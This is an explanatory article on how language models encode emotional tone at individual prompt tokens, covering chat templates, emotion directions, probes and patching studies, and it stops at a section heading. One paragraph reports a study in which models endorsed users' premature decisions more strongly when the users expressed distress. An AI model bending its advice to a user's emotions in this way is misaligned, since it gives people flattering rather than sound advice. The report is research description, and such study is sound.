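# How language models encode emotional context across the tokens of a prompt

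## What does it mean for a prompt position to carry emotional tone?

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation. It writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a special symbol. Before producing the first token of the reply, the model processes the user's whole message and computes a long list of numbers for each token in it. Some of those numbers vary with the emotional content of the text, regularly enough that a researcher can often tell a happy passage from a sad one using the numbers alone. It is harder to determine which tokens carry that information and whose emotion it concerns.

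A position in the prompt carries emotional tone if the numbers the model computes there differ systematically between texts of one emotional kind and texts of another. But what counts as an emotional kind varies between studies.

### One prompt, token by token

Suppose someone writes to a chat model during a winter power cut: "My brother was furious about the cold, but the generator is running in the basement and we're all cosy now!" The message is cheerful, but it describes a household in danger, because a fuel-burning generator gives off carbon monoxide, an odourless gas that can kill people in their sleep.

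The model does not receive this sentence on its own. Software first wraps it in a chat template, a fixed pattern of extra tokens that mark who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used programming library, stresses that the result is "still just a sequence of tokens", which the model continues as it would any other text. For Google's open Gemma models up to the third generation, Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* gives the pattern, and the generator message comes out like this:

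| Part of the prompt | Tokens, in order |
|---|---|
| Opening of the template | a marker that opens a turn, the word "user", a line break |
| User's words | My brother was furious about the cold, but the generator is running in the basement and we're all cosy now |
| Final punctuation | ! |
| Turn boundary | a marker that closes the turn, a line break, a marker that opens a turn, the word "model", a line break |
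| Pre-reply token | the last line break of the turn boundary |

The turn boundary is the handful of template tokens between the end of the user's message and the first token of the reply. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), a study of how chat models decline harmful requests, calls these "post-instruction tokens". Hugging Face warns that if a programmer leaves out the ones that mark the start of a reply, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

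Boundaries also differ between models, even closely related ones. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B descend from the same base model, but Mistral-7B-Instruct ends the user's message with a closing instruction mark and goes straight into the reply, while Zephyr-7B has a separate marker for the assistant's turn. A finding about "the third token of the boundary" in one model may have no counterpart in another.

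*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) found that models represent sentiment at emotionally charged words and also at tokens with no sentiment of their own, such as commas and names. An exclamation mark at the end of a message is a natural place to look for the same effect, so the final punctuation mark has its own row.

### What the model computes at each position

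The model keeps a vector, or ordered list of numbers, for every token, which researchers call the residual stream. In Gemma-2-9B, one of six open models studied for emotion in *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026), each vector has 3,584 numbers and passes through 42 layers. The generator prompt has roughly thirty tokens, so a researcher could inspect well over a thousand vectors, one per token at each layer.

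The vector begins as the token's embedding, a fixed entry that the model looks up for that token whatever its neighbours are. Each layer then adds to it twice. *COSMIC* (2025), another paper on refusal, sets the steps out as follows, with $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $i$ on entering layer $l$:

$$\mathbf{x}_i^{(1)} = \mathrm{Embed}(t_i)$$

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}\big)$$

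$$\mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Attn is attention, the one step that brings in information from other positions. MLP is a small neural network that works on a single position at a time. Because layers add to the vector, information from an early layer can still be there many layers later, so finding emotion in the vector at layer 30 does not show that layer 30 put it there. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) therefore distinguishes the state at a given point from the update that a particular component adds to it.

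The subscript $1\!:\!i$ in the second line matters most here. Because attention is causal, position $i$ draws only on positions 1 to $i$. In the generator message, the vector at "furious" can reflect the brother's anger but, at any layer, nothing about the generator, which is mentioned later. The vector at "generator" cannot yet reflect a danger, because people also run generators safely in the garden. The danger becomes available at "basement" and the good mood at "cosy", and the exclamation mark is the first position that can draw on the complete message. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the model represents "the prompt" as frightening without saying at which token.

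The tokens that mark the turn boundary are identical in every conversation, so their embeddings are the same whether the message is about carbon monoxide or a birthday cake. If the vectors at one of these tokens, such as "model", differ in emotional content between two prompts, the difference came from the earlier text through attention. The source is less certain for a word like "furious", because the word has some emotional tone of its own.

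After the last layer, the model converts the vector at every position into a probability for each possible next token. The program discards the predictions made inside the user's message, because the next token is already there. It first uses a prediction at the pre-reply token, to pick the first token of the reply. The vector at that position must therefore contain whatever that choice depends on.

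Earlier positions may also hold information that helps the reply, since later positions can draw on them, but they need not hold any. The pre-reply token only has to support predicting the reply's first token, which may be a bland "I" or "Please". Every later token of the reply can draw on the user's words directly, so a weak emotional signal at the pre-reply token would not show that the model had lost the tone of the conversation.

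In newer models, the token before the model starts to write can be far from the token before the first visible word of its answer. In the format that Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* describes, a model with thinking mode on writes private reasoning before the answer that the user reads. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* measures at the token just before the visible answer. The two positions are the same when a model writes no reasoning first.

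### Directions, probes and the two axes of emotion

A list of 3,584 numbers can't be read by eye, so most work on emotion in language models assumes that a concept such as sadness corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, and that the further a vector lies along that direction, the sadder the text. Researchers usually find the direction by averaging vectors over many texts of one emotion and subtracting the average over other texts. The assumption has decent support for plain positive and negative sentiment, where Tigges and colleagues found that one direction captures most of the variation across a range of models and tasks.

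Hollowell (2026) points out in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* that a single direction does not record whose emotion it is. A strong reading on an "anger" direction at the exclamation mark, for example, would not show whether the brother or the writer is angry. This limit applies to everything below.

A probe is a simple function, usually of the form $w^\top x + b$, that researchers fit to labelled examples to predict a property from a vector. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted one to Gemma-3-27B's vectors at the end-of-turn token, which marks the end of the user's message. Using only a task's vector, the probe predicted how strongly the model favoured that task, with a correlation of about 0.87 on tasks outside the fitting set.

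An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the model may make little use of it. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues, 2026) examined eight emotion directions in two small Qwen models. Probes given only the readings on those directions classified tweets as positive or negative with 89 and 91 percent accuracy. Yet removing the directions from the models' vectors reduced the models' own accuracy at the task by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions of matched size.

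Psychologists often describe emotions by two quantities instead of a list of names. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how intense or activated it is. Contentment, for example, is pleasant and calm, while terror is unpleasant and intense. Hollowell traces the idea to Charles Osgood's studies of word meaning in the 1950s and James Russell's 1980 circular map of emotions.

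Language models arrange emotion concepts in a similar way, at least for valence. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur et al., 2026) computed vectors for 171 emotions in two open models and looked for the axis along which those vectors differ most. At the best layer, that axis correlated with human valence ratings at 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the whole layout of emotions with human ratings, using both quantities at once, and found significant agreement in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B.

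The evidence for arousal on its own is weaker. In the study by van der Ben and colleagues, its correlation reached 0.45 when they extracted the vectors from stories written by Gemma, but at most about 0.2 when the stories were written by Apertus. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.67 in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, close to the 0.66 that Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, he got this result only with the full set of 171 emotions and only in later layers, and he did not count it as a replication.

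Even perfect measurements of both quantities would not always identify the emotion. The brother's fury and the fear that a generator in a basement ought to inspire are both unpleasant and intense, so they are close together on these two axes. A researcher who found "unpleasant, intense" at the pre-reply token could not tell which of them the model was carrying forward.

None of this is evidence that a model feels anything. A direction for sadness is a regularity in how a program encodes text about sadness, and a program can encode sadness without feeling it. Khan and colleagues define emotion vectors as directions associated with labelled content, not as subjective experience. Gilg and colleagues discuss the question further because their preference direction influences what the model chooses, and under some theories of consciousness, a representation of that type is necessary, though not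 sufficient, for experiences that feel good or bad. They decline to conclude that language models have such experiences.

### Four things that "emotion in the prompt" can mean

The generator message contains four emotional facts, and no two of them agree.

| What the emotion belongs to | In the generator message |
|---|---|
| A word | anger, which "furious" names |
| A person | contentment in the writer, and in the brother an anger that has passed |
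| The situation | danger, which would frighten anyone who understood it |
| The coming reply | urgent concern, if the model answers well |

Researchers who built emotion classifiers ran into these distinctions well before anyone looked for emotion inside chat models. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) lists several possible targets, including what a speaker feels, what the speaker tries to convey, what a reader feels, what the people in the text feel, and how emotional the wording is regardless of whose emotion it is. Many systems measure only the wording, according to Mohammad, although their stated goal is one of the others. He also states that a machine can never infer a person's true emotional state, so "the user's feeling" here can only mean the feeling that a sensible reader would attribute to the writer from the text.

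The emotion a word names is the easiest part of emotional tone to separate from the rest, because a writer can convey emotion without emotion words. Keeman did so in 96 short scenes, one of which describes a table set for two with an untouched plate, a cold coffee and a small urn. In all six models, probes distinguished these scenes from matched neutral ones without error. Identifying the right emotion out of eight was harder, with scores 1 to 7 percent lower than on texts full of emotion words. A perfect score on fewer than two hundred texts by one writer is suspect, and Keeman ran further checks, in which elaborate neutral stories scored 0.04 on the probe and emotional ones scored 0.999. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), which presents an enlarged version of the collection, reports that four scenes for each pairing of emotion and topic were too few for finer tests.

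These scenes rule out the idea that models merely detect words like "devastated", but they don't distinguish a person's emotion from the emotional tone of the situation. In the kitchen table scene, the event is sad and the person sitting there is presumably sad too, so a probe could be detecting either.

People's emotions often differ from what their situations suggest. *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (Klinger, 2023) recounts an experiment in which people described an event that had caused them a particular emotion and other people then guessed the emotion. Most readers took "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt" as sad, but the writer had been proud. The difference came from appraisal, the psychologists' term for how someone evaluates an event with regard to themselves. The sad reading goes with having no control over what happens, while the proud one goes with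 being in charge. Several people in one text can differ in the same way, so *Experiencer-Specific Emotion and Appraisal Prediction* (2022) assigns an emotion to each participant separately.

Experimenters can also keep the facts of a situation fixed and vary the user's emotion. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement of Premature Decisions* (2026) tested how six commercial models advised users who were making decisions too early. When the user also expressed distress, the average strength of endorsement, as rated by an independent judge model, rose from 27.9 to 41.8. It barely changed in Claude Opus and rose by 25 points in Gemini Pro. The study measured only replies, so it shows that a user's distress can change a model's answer, but not where inside the model that distress is represented.

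*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar control to the internal vectors. It tells the same event positively and negatively, in various tones and for various audiences, and takes the difference between the vectors for the two versions. Part of that difference is a direction common to all the tellings, and part depends on the tone and audience. The vectors therefore reflect how the event is told as well as whether the telling is positive or negative.

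The tone of the coming reply differs from the other kinds of tone because the reply doesn't exist yet while the model processes the prompt. A vector can carry that tone only as a prediction, which we can check only by letting the model write the reply. The reply's tone also need not match anything in the message. For example, a good answer to the generator message would be neither furious nor cosy.

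In ordinary conversation all four tend to agree. Someone writes "I'm devastated", is devastated, has suffered something that would devastate most people, and gets a gentle answer. A probe that scores well on such messages might be tracking any of the four, and a higher score would not show which. The generator message helps separate them. If the vector at the pre-reply token tracks the writer's feelings, it should represent pleasure, and if it tracks the danger or the tone of the reply, it should represent alarm. Distinguishing the danger from the reply requires another change, such as an instruction to answer everything as a joke, which changes the tone of the reply but not the danger from the gas in the basement.

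## How is an emotion measured at a single token?

To estimate how much fear the vector at "basement" carries, researchers usually take a direction averaged from other texts and measure the vector along it. Such directions distinguish emotional passages from other passages well, but measurements at a single token are noisier. These measurements are hardest to trust at template tokens, which are usually absent from the texts used to compute the direction.

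### From labelled stories to a score

Researchers call the averaging method difference of means. It needs texts with emotion labels, such as short stories in which a character grieves although the word "grief" never appears. The researcher runs each story $i$ through the model, keeps the residual-stream vectors $\mathbf{h}_{i,t}$ from one layer, and averages them over a chosen set of positions $P_i$:

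$$\bar{\mathbf{h}}_i = \frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{t \in P_i} \mathbf{h}_{i,t}$$

Averaging again, over the $N_e$ stories with emotion $e$, gives that emotion's mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}_e$. Subtracting the average over all $n$ emotions gives its direction $\mathbf{v}_e$:

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_e = \frac{1}{N_e}\sum_{i:\,y_i = e} \bar{\mathbf{h}}_i, \qquad \mathbf{v}_e = \boldsymbol{\mu}_e - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$$

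The subtraction cancels whatever the stories have in common, such as being in English and being fiction.

Studies differ in what they subtract, and only some of these differences change the vector's direction. Khan and colleagues subtract the mean of the other seven emotions instead of the mean of all eight. This makes the vector longer by a factor of $n/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of emotions, but doesn't change its direction. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, subtracts the mean of neutral stories in one of two methods, which does change the direction. Each vector then keeps the part that separates emotional writing in general from neutral writing, so all of them lean the same way. Jeong found that the cosine similarity of even "happy" and "sad" was never below 0.32, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite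 one. The paper mainly discusses another cause, the tendency of a model's vectors to cluster in a narrow cone. But vectors measured from the mean of all the emotions add up to zero, so they cannot all lean the same way in any model.

A direction built in this way can still contain features that have nothing to do with emotion. If the angry stories happen to have more dialogue than the others, the anger direction will partly be a dialogue direction. The usual remedy is to run neutral texts through the model and find the directions along which their vectors vary most, with a standard technique called principal component analysis. The researcher keeps enough of these components, $\mathbf{u}_1$ to $\mathbf{u}_k$, to cover half of the variance in the neutral texts, and removes them from the emotion direction:

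$$\tilde{\mathbf{v}}_e = \mathbf{v}_e - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (\mathbf{v}_e \cdot \mathbf{u}_j)\,\mathbf{u}_j$$

The score of a token is then the length of its vector's shadow on the cleaned direction:

$$s_e(t) = \frac{\mathbf{h}_t \cdot \tilde{\mathbf{v}}_e}{\lVert \tilde{\mathbf{v}}_e \rVert}$$

This number grows with the length of the token's own vector, so a token with an unusually long vector can score high on many directions at once. Some researchers divide by that length too, which turns the score into a cosine similarity.

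### An example with two numbers per vector

Suppose a model's vectors had only two numbers each. The mean vector for sad texts is (3, 2), and the mean vector for happy texts is (−1, 0). The average of these two means is (1, 1), so the sadness direction is (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 1).

Suppose also that the second number tracks how formal the writing is, and that neutral texts vary mainly in formality. Their main component is then (0, 1). The sad texts happened to be more formal than the happy ones, so the sadness direction contains one unit of this component. Removing that unit leaves (2, 0).

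Suppose a token from a very formal, emotionless passage, such as the small print of a warranty, has the vector (0, 4).

| Vector | Score on (2, 1), before cleaning | Score on (2, 0), after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of sad texts, (3, 2) | 3.58 | 3 |
| Mean of happy texts, (−1, 0) | −0.89 | −1 |
| Neutral token, (0, 4) | 1.79 | 0 |

Before cleaning, the warranty token scores (0 × 2 + 4 × 1)/√5 = 1.79. The midpoint between the happy and sad means is 1.34, so a researcher using that threshold would label the token sad only because the warranty is formal. Cleaning reduces its score to zero.

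A score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other texts or tokens, so zero does not mean "no emotion". After cleaning, the halfway point is 1, so the warranty token is now on the happy side of it.

Cleaning also removes any emotional difference between sad and happy texts that lies along (0, 1). Khan and colleagues therefore tested both the original and cleaned directions in their two Qwen models, using short online comments with emotion labels. They measured how often a comment with a given emotion scored higher than a comment without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cleaning raised the average from 0.616 to 0.883 in the smaller model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger one.

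The size of that gain probably comes from a peculiarity of the two models. At the layers the study used, a single component accounted for more than 99 percent of the variance among neutral texts, so an uncleaned score would mostly have measured that component. Yet cleaning lowered the accuracy of the study's tweet classifiers, which received all eight scores, by a little over half a percentage point in each model. Such a classifier can learn weights that cancel out a shared component. Cleaning matters much more when someone reads one score at one token, because there are no other scores to cancel the component with.

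### The method at full scale

The largest open test of this method is Hollowell's September 2026 replication of the work by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic. It used the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which was not trained as a chat assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 stories, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. Every topic appears equally often under every emotion, so the subtraction cancels the topics as well. Hollowell checked 300 stories by hand and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion, though he was the only judge.

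He averaged each story's vectors from the 50th token onward, reasoning that a story's emotion is established by then. The cleaning step used 500 neutral dialogues between a person and an assistant, and removed 18 percent of the variance in the emotion vectors. The main results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

To check whether the arrangement of the 171 directions matches human judgments, Hollowell found the two axes along which the directions differ most and compared them with people's ratings of emotion words in a 1977 study by Russell and Mehrabian. Across the 45 emotions that appear in both lists, the first axis correlated with ratings of valence (pleasantness) at 0.72, with a 95 percent interval of 0.54 to 0.85. The second correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.67, with an interval of 0.48 to 0.80. The intervals are wide because the sample is small. Neither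 axis correlated much with the other rating, so each mainly tracks one of the two.

The arousal result did not count as a replication because it held only for the full set of emotions and in later layers. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation between arousal and the second axis fell to 0.43, and in earlier layers the correlation changed sign. Information about arousal was still present, since a fit that could combine several axes and use the human ratings matched arousal at 0.89, although a fit with that much freedom can match the ratings more easily. The results don't support the idea that the model keeps arousal on one fixed axis that a researcher can find without using the ratings.

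The choice of story writer made a large difference to van der Ben and colleagues' arousal results, but it changed their best valence correlation by only 0.04 in each model. A single token's reading on a valence direction is therefore better supported than its reading on an arousal direction.

### What averaging hides

Each of Hollowell's directions is an average over 1,200 stories and all the tokens in them after the first 49. Success at that scale says little about any one token, for a reason that follows from the formula. The score of an average is the average of the scores:

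$$\bar{\mathbf{h}} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{v}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{t \in P} \mathbf{h}_t \cdot \hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ is the emotion direction scaled to length 1. Scores along this direction can separate whole texts very well and still be nearly useless at single tokens. Suppose that tokens in sad texts score 1 point higher on average than tokens in other texts, and that scores within each group have a standard deviation of 5. If we pick one token from a sad text and one from another text, the sad one scores higher only about 56 percent of the time. If we average 100 tokens from each text, and their scores vary independently, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.5 and the sad text scores higher about 92 percent of the time. Neighbouring tokens in real text resemble each other, so averaging helps less than this in practice.

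For all their results, Khan and colleagues averaged each text's vectors over every token except the special ones, both when they built the directions and when they scored new texts. Their figures of 0.88 and 0.89 therefore measure how well the directions sort whole comments, not the emotion at individual tokens.

Hollowell examined single tokens in 47,274 documents that were not used to build the directions. For every emotion, the stories for that emotion scored above ordinary text by at least 1.01 times the spread of scores in ordinary text, with a median of 2.08 times. The gap was widest for distinctive states such as "playful" and narrowest for general distress such as "troubled" and "upset", which is also common in ordinary text. The highest-scoring passages usually fit the emotion. But for more than half of the emotions, the single highest-scoring token was a number, a punctuation mark,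 a space or a function word such as "the". He concluded that the directions reliably find emotional passages but are often misleading about where in the passage the emotion is.

A researcher can avoid the mismatch by building the direction from single tokens. Jeong did this in nine small models, using two methods. The first took the last token of a ready-made passage, and the second took the token halfway through a story the model had written. The second method gave emotion vectors that were further apart in all seven comparisons that were possible. In SmolLM2 1.7B, for example, the average cosine similarity between emotions was 0.67 with ready-made passages and 0.36 with the model's own stories. But the methods also differed in who wrote the texts and in how many there were for each emotion (three passages in the first, ten stories in the second), so the result does not show that a middle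 token is a better place to read than a last token.

Building the direction from one position also uses less data from each text, because a 200-token story then supplies one vector instead of 200. The direction becomes noisier unless the researcher collects more texts.

### Trained classifiers and what they can learn by themselves

The main alternative to difference of means is to train a classifier. A mean difference uses the labels only to decide which vectors to average, whereas training adjusts a weight for every number in the vector until the predictions fit the labels. The classifier can therefore take account of how much each number varies. In the two-number example, suppose that the vectors in each class vary with a variance of 1 in the first number and 16 in the second, with no correlation between them. A classical linear classifier weights the difference between the class means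 by the inverse of the variances:

$$\mathbf{w} \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{sad}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{happy}}) = \left(\tfrac{4}{1},\, \tfrac{2}{16}\right) = (4,\, 0.125)$$

This is nearly the cleaned direction (2, 0), and the classifier has arrived there without any neutral texts.

In practice, the extra freedom improves accuracy somewhat. Khan and colleagues compared classifiers that received the whole averaged vector with classifiers that received only the eight emotion scores. On sentences from film reviews, the whole vector gave 89.1 percent accuracy in the smaller model and 91.3 percent in the larger one, compared with 81.9 and 79.1 percent for the eight scores. On tweets, the gap was about three points. The comparison is imperfect for our purpose because both kinds of classifier were trained, and the task was to tell positive from negative text, not to recognise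 an emotion. But it shows that eight mean differences leave out some of the relevant information in the vector.

A probe's freedom to fit its training data can also make it a worse measure of emotion. According to Hollowell, Sofroniew and colleagues tried a probe trained to detect a character's lasting emotional state. The passages where it scored highest had little visible emotional content, and its scores on ordinary documents were very low. They interpreted this as overfitting, meaning the probe had learned quirks of its training texts instead of the emotion.

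*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to find out how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang tested probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

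A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, and the difference between them, its selectivity, was 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3 on the real task but 92.8 on the control, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy was poor evidence about ELMo. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second, 97.2 against 96.6, but the second had a higher selectivity, 31.4, probably because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word.

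This control also works for emotion at ordinary words. Researchers can assign random emotions to words such as "furious" and "cosy" and measure how accurately the probe predicts them. The control fails at template tokens because they are the same in every prompt. The word "model" in the turn boundary, for example, would always have the same random emotion, so a probe could score 100 percent by always giving that answer.

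*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a control that would work there. Its probes predict whether a vector from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched in elsewhere. The control shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position. Position information then gives a probe no advantage over the control, so any advantage has to come from differences between vectors at that position. All 50 probes at the main layers kept an advantage, which averaged 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B on the same scale from 0.5 to 1 as before. The equivalent for emotion is to shuffle the emotion labels among prompts and fit the probe again at the same template token. The same shuffle works for a mean difference.

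*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind control tasks, that a vector cannot contain information about random labels. The objection has some force, since a vector that identifies the word "dog" also contains everything needed to look up the random label for "dog". The paper tested a method that extracts a property with a prompt, and the method scored 74.5 percent on a control task with random parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, this made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits are needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Transmission takes more bits when the probe needs a complicated rule, and the paper reports that this measure does not require the careful tuning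 of probes that selectivity does.

### How much the details matter

Two studies can both use difference of means on the same model and get unrelated results. The clearest evidence comes from Jeong's *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), which Hollowell cites as a reason for copying every published setting of the original study. For each version of the method, Jeong computed the cosine similarity between every pair of emotion vectors, then checked whether two versions ranked the pairs in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means that both versions rank the pairs identically, from most to least similar.

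With one fixed method, different models agreed well. Across five families of small models, the correlations between chat versions ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. Then Jeong kept the model fixed and changed eight settings of the method together:

- the number of prompts and the number of samples
- whether the model chose its words at random, and how much it could write
- the token position and the layer
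- whether the text had a chat template around it
- which average to subtract

The correlation between the two versions was close to zero, at 0.019 in Mistral 7B and 0.033 in Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that changing the settings can matter far more than changing the model.

Jeong changed all eight settings at once, so the result does not show that token position caused the disagreement. One version also used a single sample where the other used ten, and vectors from so little text may disagree simply because they are noisy. The paper is also inconsistent about whether one version ran with its numbers rounded to 8 bits. Rounding alone made a large difference in Jeong's tests, where the correlation between 16-bit and 8-bit versions of the same method was 0.22 in Mistral and 0.53 in Llama. Hollowell tested a milder change, from 32 to 16 bits, and found that his vectors stayed almost identical,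 with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998.

The method is still useful, but these limitations restrict which comparisons are safe. If one study finds more sadness at commas and another finds more at the end of the message, they may disagree because they used different settings. Comparing two positions in the same prompts, with the same direction and layer, avoids that problem but introduces another if one position is a template token.

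### Why template tokens are a hard case

An emotion direction averaged over stories can measure emotion poorly at a template token, even if the token's vector contains plenty of emotional information. One likely reason is that the vector at "model" in the turn boundary has a large part that is the same in every conversation, because the token and its surroundings are always the same. This constant offset can project onto an emotion direction, as the warranty's formality did.

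In the two-number example, suppose a template token has the vector (0.3, 4) after a sad message and (−0.3, 4) after a happy one. Its scores on the uncleaned direction are 2.06 and 1.52. Both are above the halfway point of 1.34, so the token appears sad whichever message the user wrote. Subtracting the token's average score over many prompts, 1.79, leaves +0.27 after the sad message and −0.27 after the happy one.

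Hollowell ran into a similar problem when he scored 12 emotional scenarios at the last token of the user's turn instead of averaging across tokens. The expected emotion scored highest in none of them, and each emotion direction had its own large offset at that position. When he subtracted each emotion's average score over the scenarios, the expected emotion ranked in the top 15 of 171 in all 12 cases. By chance, it would rank that high in about one of the 12. But he adopted this scoring only after the strict test had failed, so he treats it as a clue to the problem rather than a result. He used cleaned vectors by default throughout, which suggests that removing the components of neutral text does not reliably remove such offsets.

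The second reason, which is harder to correct, is that sad stories contain sad words, so a direction averaged over them partly reflects the words themselves. Hollowell found that averaging the fixed embeddings of the stories' tokens, without running any of the model's layers, gave a valence correlation of 0.48. A template token has no sad embedding, and the model may store the information that attention brings to it in a different direction from the one that encodes the word "tears". In that case, subtracting an average would not help, because the measurement would still use the wrong direction.

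A low score at a template token is therefore weak evidence that the emotion is absent. To test for absence, a researcher would have to build a new direction at that token, as Gilg and colleagues did for preferences at the end-of-turn token, and compare it with directions built from shuffled labels. This takes many prompts because each one provides only one vector. The prompts must also be labeled with whose emotion they describe.

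## Which tokens in a prompt hold its emotional content?

A prompt usually holds its emotional content in several tokens, including some with no emotional meaning of their own. The best evidence comes from studies of positive and negative sentiment in small models. In one experiment, two commas influenced a model's prediction about as much as the emotional phrases before them. The evidence for specific emotions in larger models is weaker, partly because a token can score high on an emotion direction for reasons unrelated to emotion.

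### Why the emotional word is not enough

The vector at an emotional word changes with the words before it. Tigges and colleagues collected 27 examples of negated words, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it", and measured their sentiment scores in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. Between the first and the tenth layer, the score at the negated word flipped in 78 to 100 percent of cases, depending on how they computed the sentiment direction.

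However, as with "furious" in the generator message, the word's vector cannot reflect anything that comes later. A token that depends on the overall sentiment can draw on several emotional words separately, or on one position where an earlier layer has already combined them. The end of a clause is a plausible place to combine them, because the clause is complete and a comma has little meaning of its own to store.

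### Sentiment at commas, full stops and names

Tigges and colleagues found this kind of gathering in GPT-2 and Pythia models and called it the summarization motif. Both model families continue text and have no chat training. The models studied had between 85 million and 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Their main tool was activation patching. They ran the model on a positive and a negative version of the same text, copied some of its internal values from one run into the other, and measured how much the logit difference changed. The logit difference is the model's raw score for the correct next word minus its score for the opposite one.

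The simplest task was to complete a short film review, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is". In GPT-2 small, nine attention heads (parallel units within a layer that move information between positions) were mostly responsible for the completion. Some heads moved sentiment directly from "horrible" and "hated" to the last token. Others formed an indirect route, in which two heads moved sentiment to the second "movie" and later heads moved it from there to the last token. Patching those two heads' contributions to the indirect route changed the logit difference by only 7 percent for one head and 4 percent for the other.

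The indirect route mattered more in a harder task. Each story in this task describes one person who hates parties and another who loves them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The text ends with "John feels very", and the model has to complete it with "excited" or "nervous". Pythia 2.8B was the smallest model that could do this. Some of its attention heads moved information from the comma after John's preference to the second "John" and to "feels", and others moved it from those two tokens to the last token, "very".

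To measure how much information passed through the commas, they patched the values the heads pick up at each position, using values from a story with the preferences reversed. They also froze the attention pattern so the model could not attend to other tokens instead.

| What they patched | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Preference phrases and their commas | −75% |
| Preference phrases only | −38% |
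| The two commas only | −37% |

Because attention was frozen, these figures measure how much the commas contribute when the model attends to them as usual, not how well it would perform if it could attend to other tokens instead.

Distance also made a difference. When they put a full stop after each preference and added irrelevant sentences about hats and walks, the full stops became more important relative to the phrases:

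| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of the full stops divided by effect of the phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

This suggests that gathered sentiment could matter even more in a long conversation, but 22 tokens is only a sentence or two. Distance can't be the whole explanation, since the commas in the earlier comparison matched the phrases without any added text.

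In the strongest test, Tigges and colleagues had Pythia 2.8B label real film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as positive or negative. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model labelled correctly, so its accuracy started at 100 percent. Then they removed the sentiment direction from the vectors at every layer.

| What they removed | Accuracy afterwards | Fall in logit difference |
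|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction at every token | 62% | 71% |
| Sentiment direction at commas only | 82% | 18% |
| Random directions at every token | over 99% | under 1% |

The commas therefore accounted for 18 of the 38 points of lost accuracy, or nearly half. The paper emphasises this figure, but the share is only about a quarter (18 out of 71) when measured by logit difference. Replacing the entire vector at each comma with an average comma vector reduced accuracy by 19 points, hardly more than removing the sentiment direction alone. Most of what the commas contributed to this task thus seems to be sentiment.

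Much of this work used artificial templates, and Tigges and colleagues warn that small datasets and many choices of settings and metrics make it easy to get flattering results. The method that found the direction for the film-review test can also overfit, because it selects the direction that changes the model's output most. The comparison with random directions shows that removing just any direction would not have done the same damage. But to show that commas are special, a researcher would also have to remove the direction at an equal number of other neutral words.

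### Do other models gather information at punctuation?

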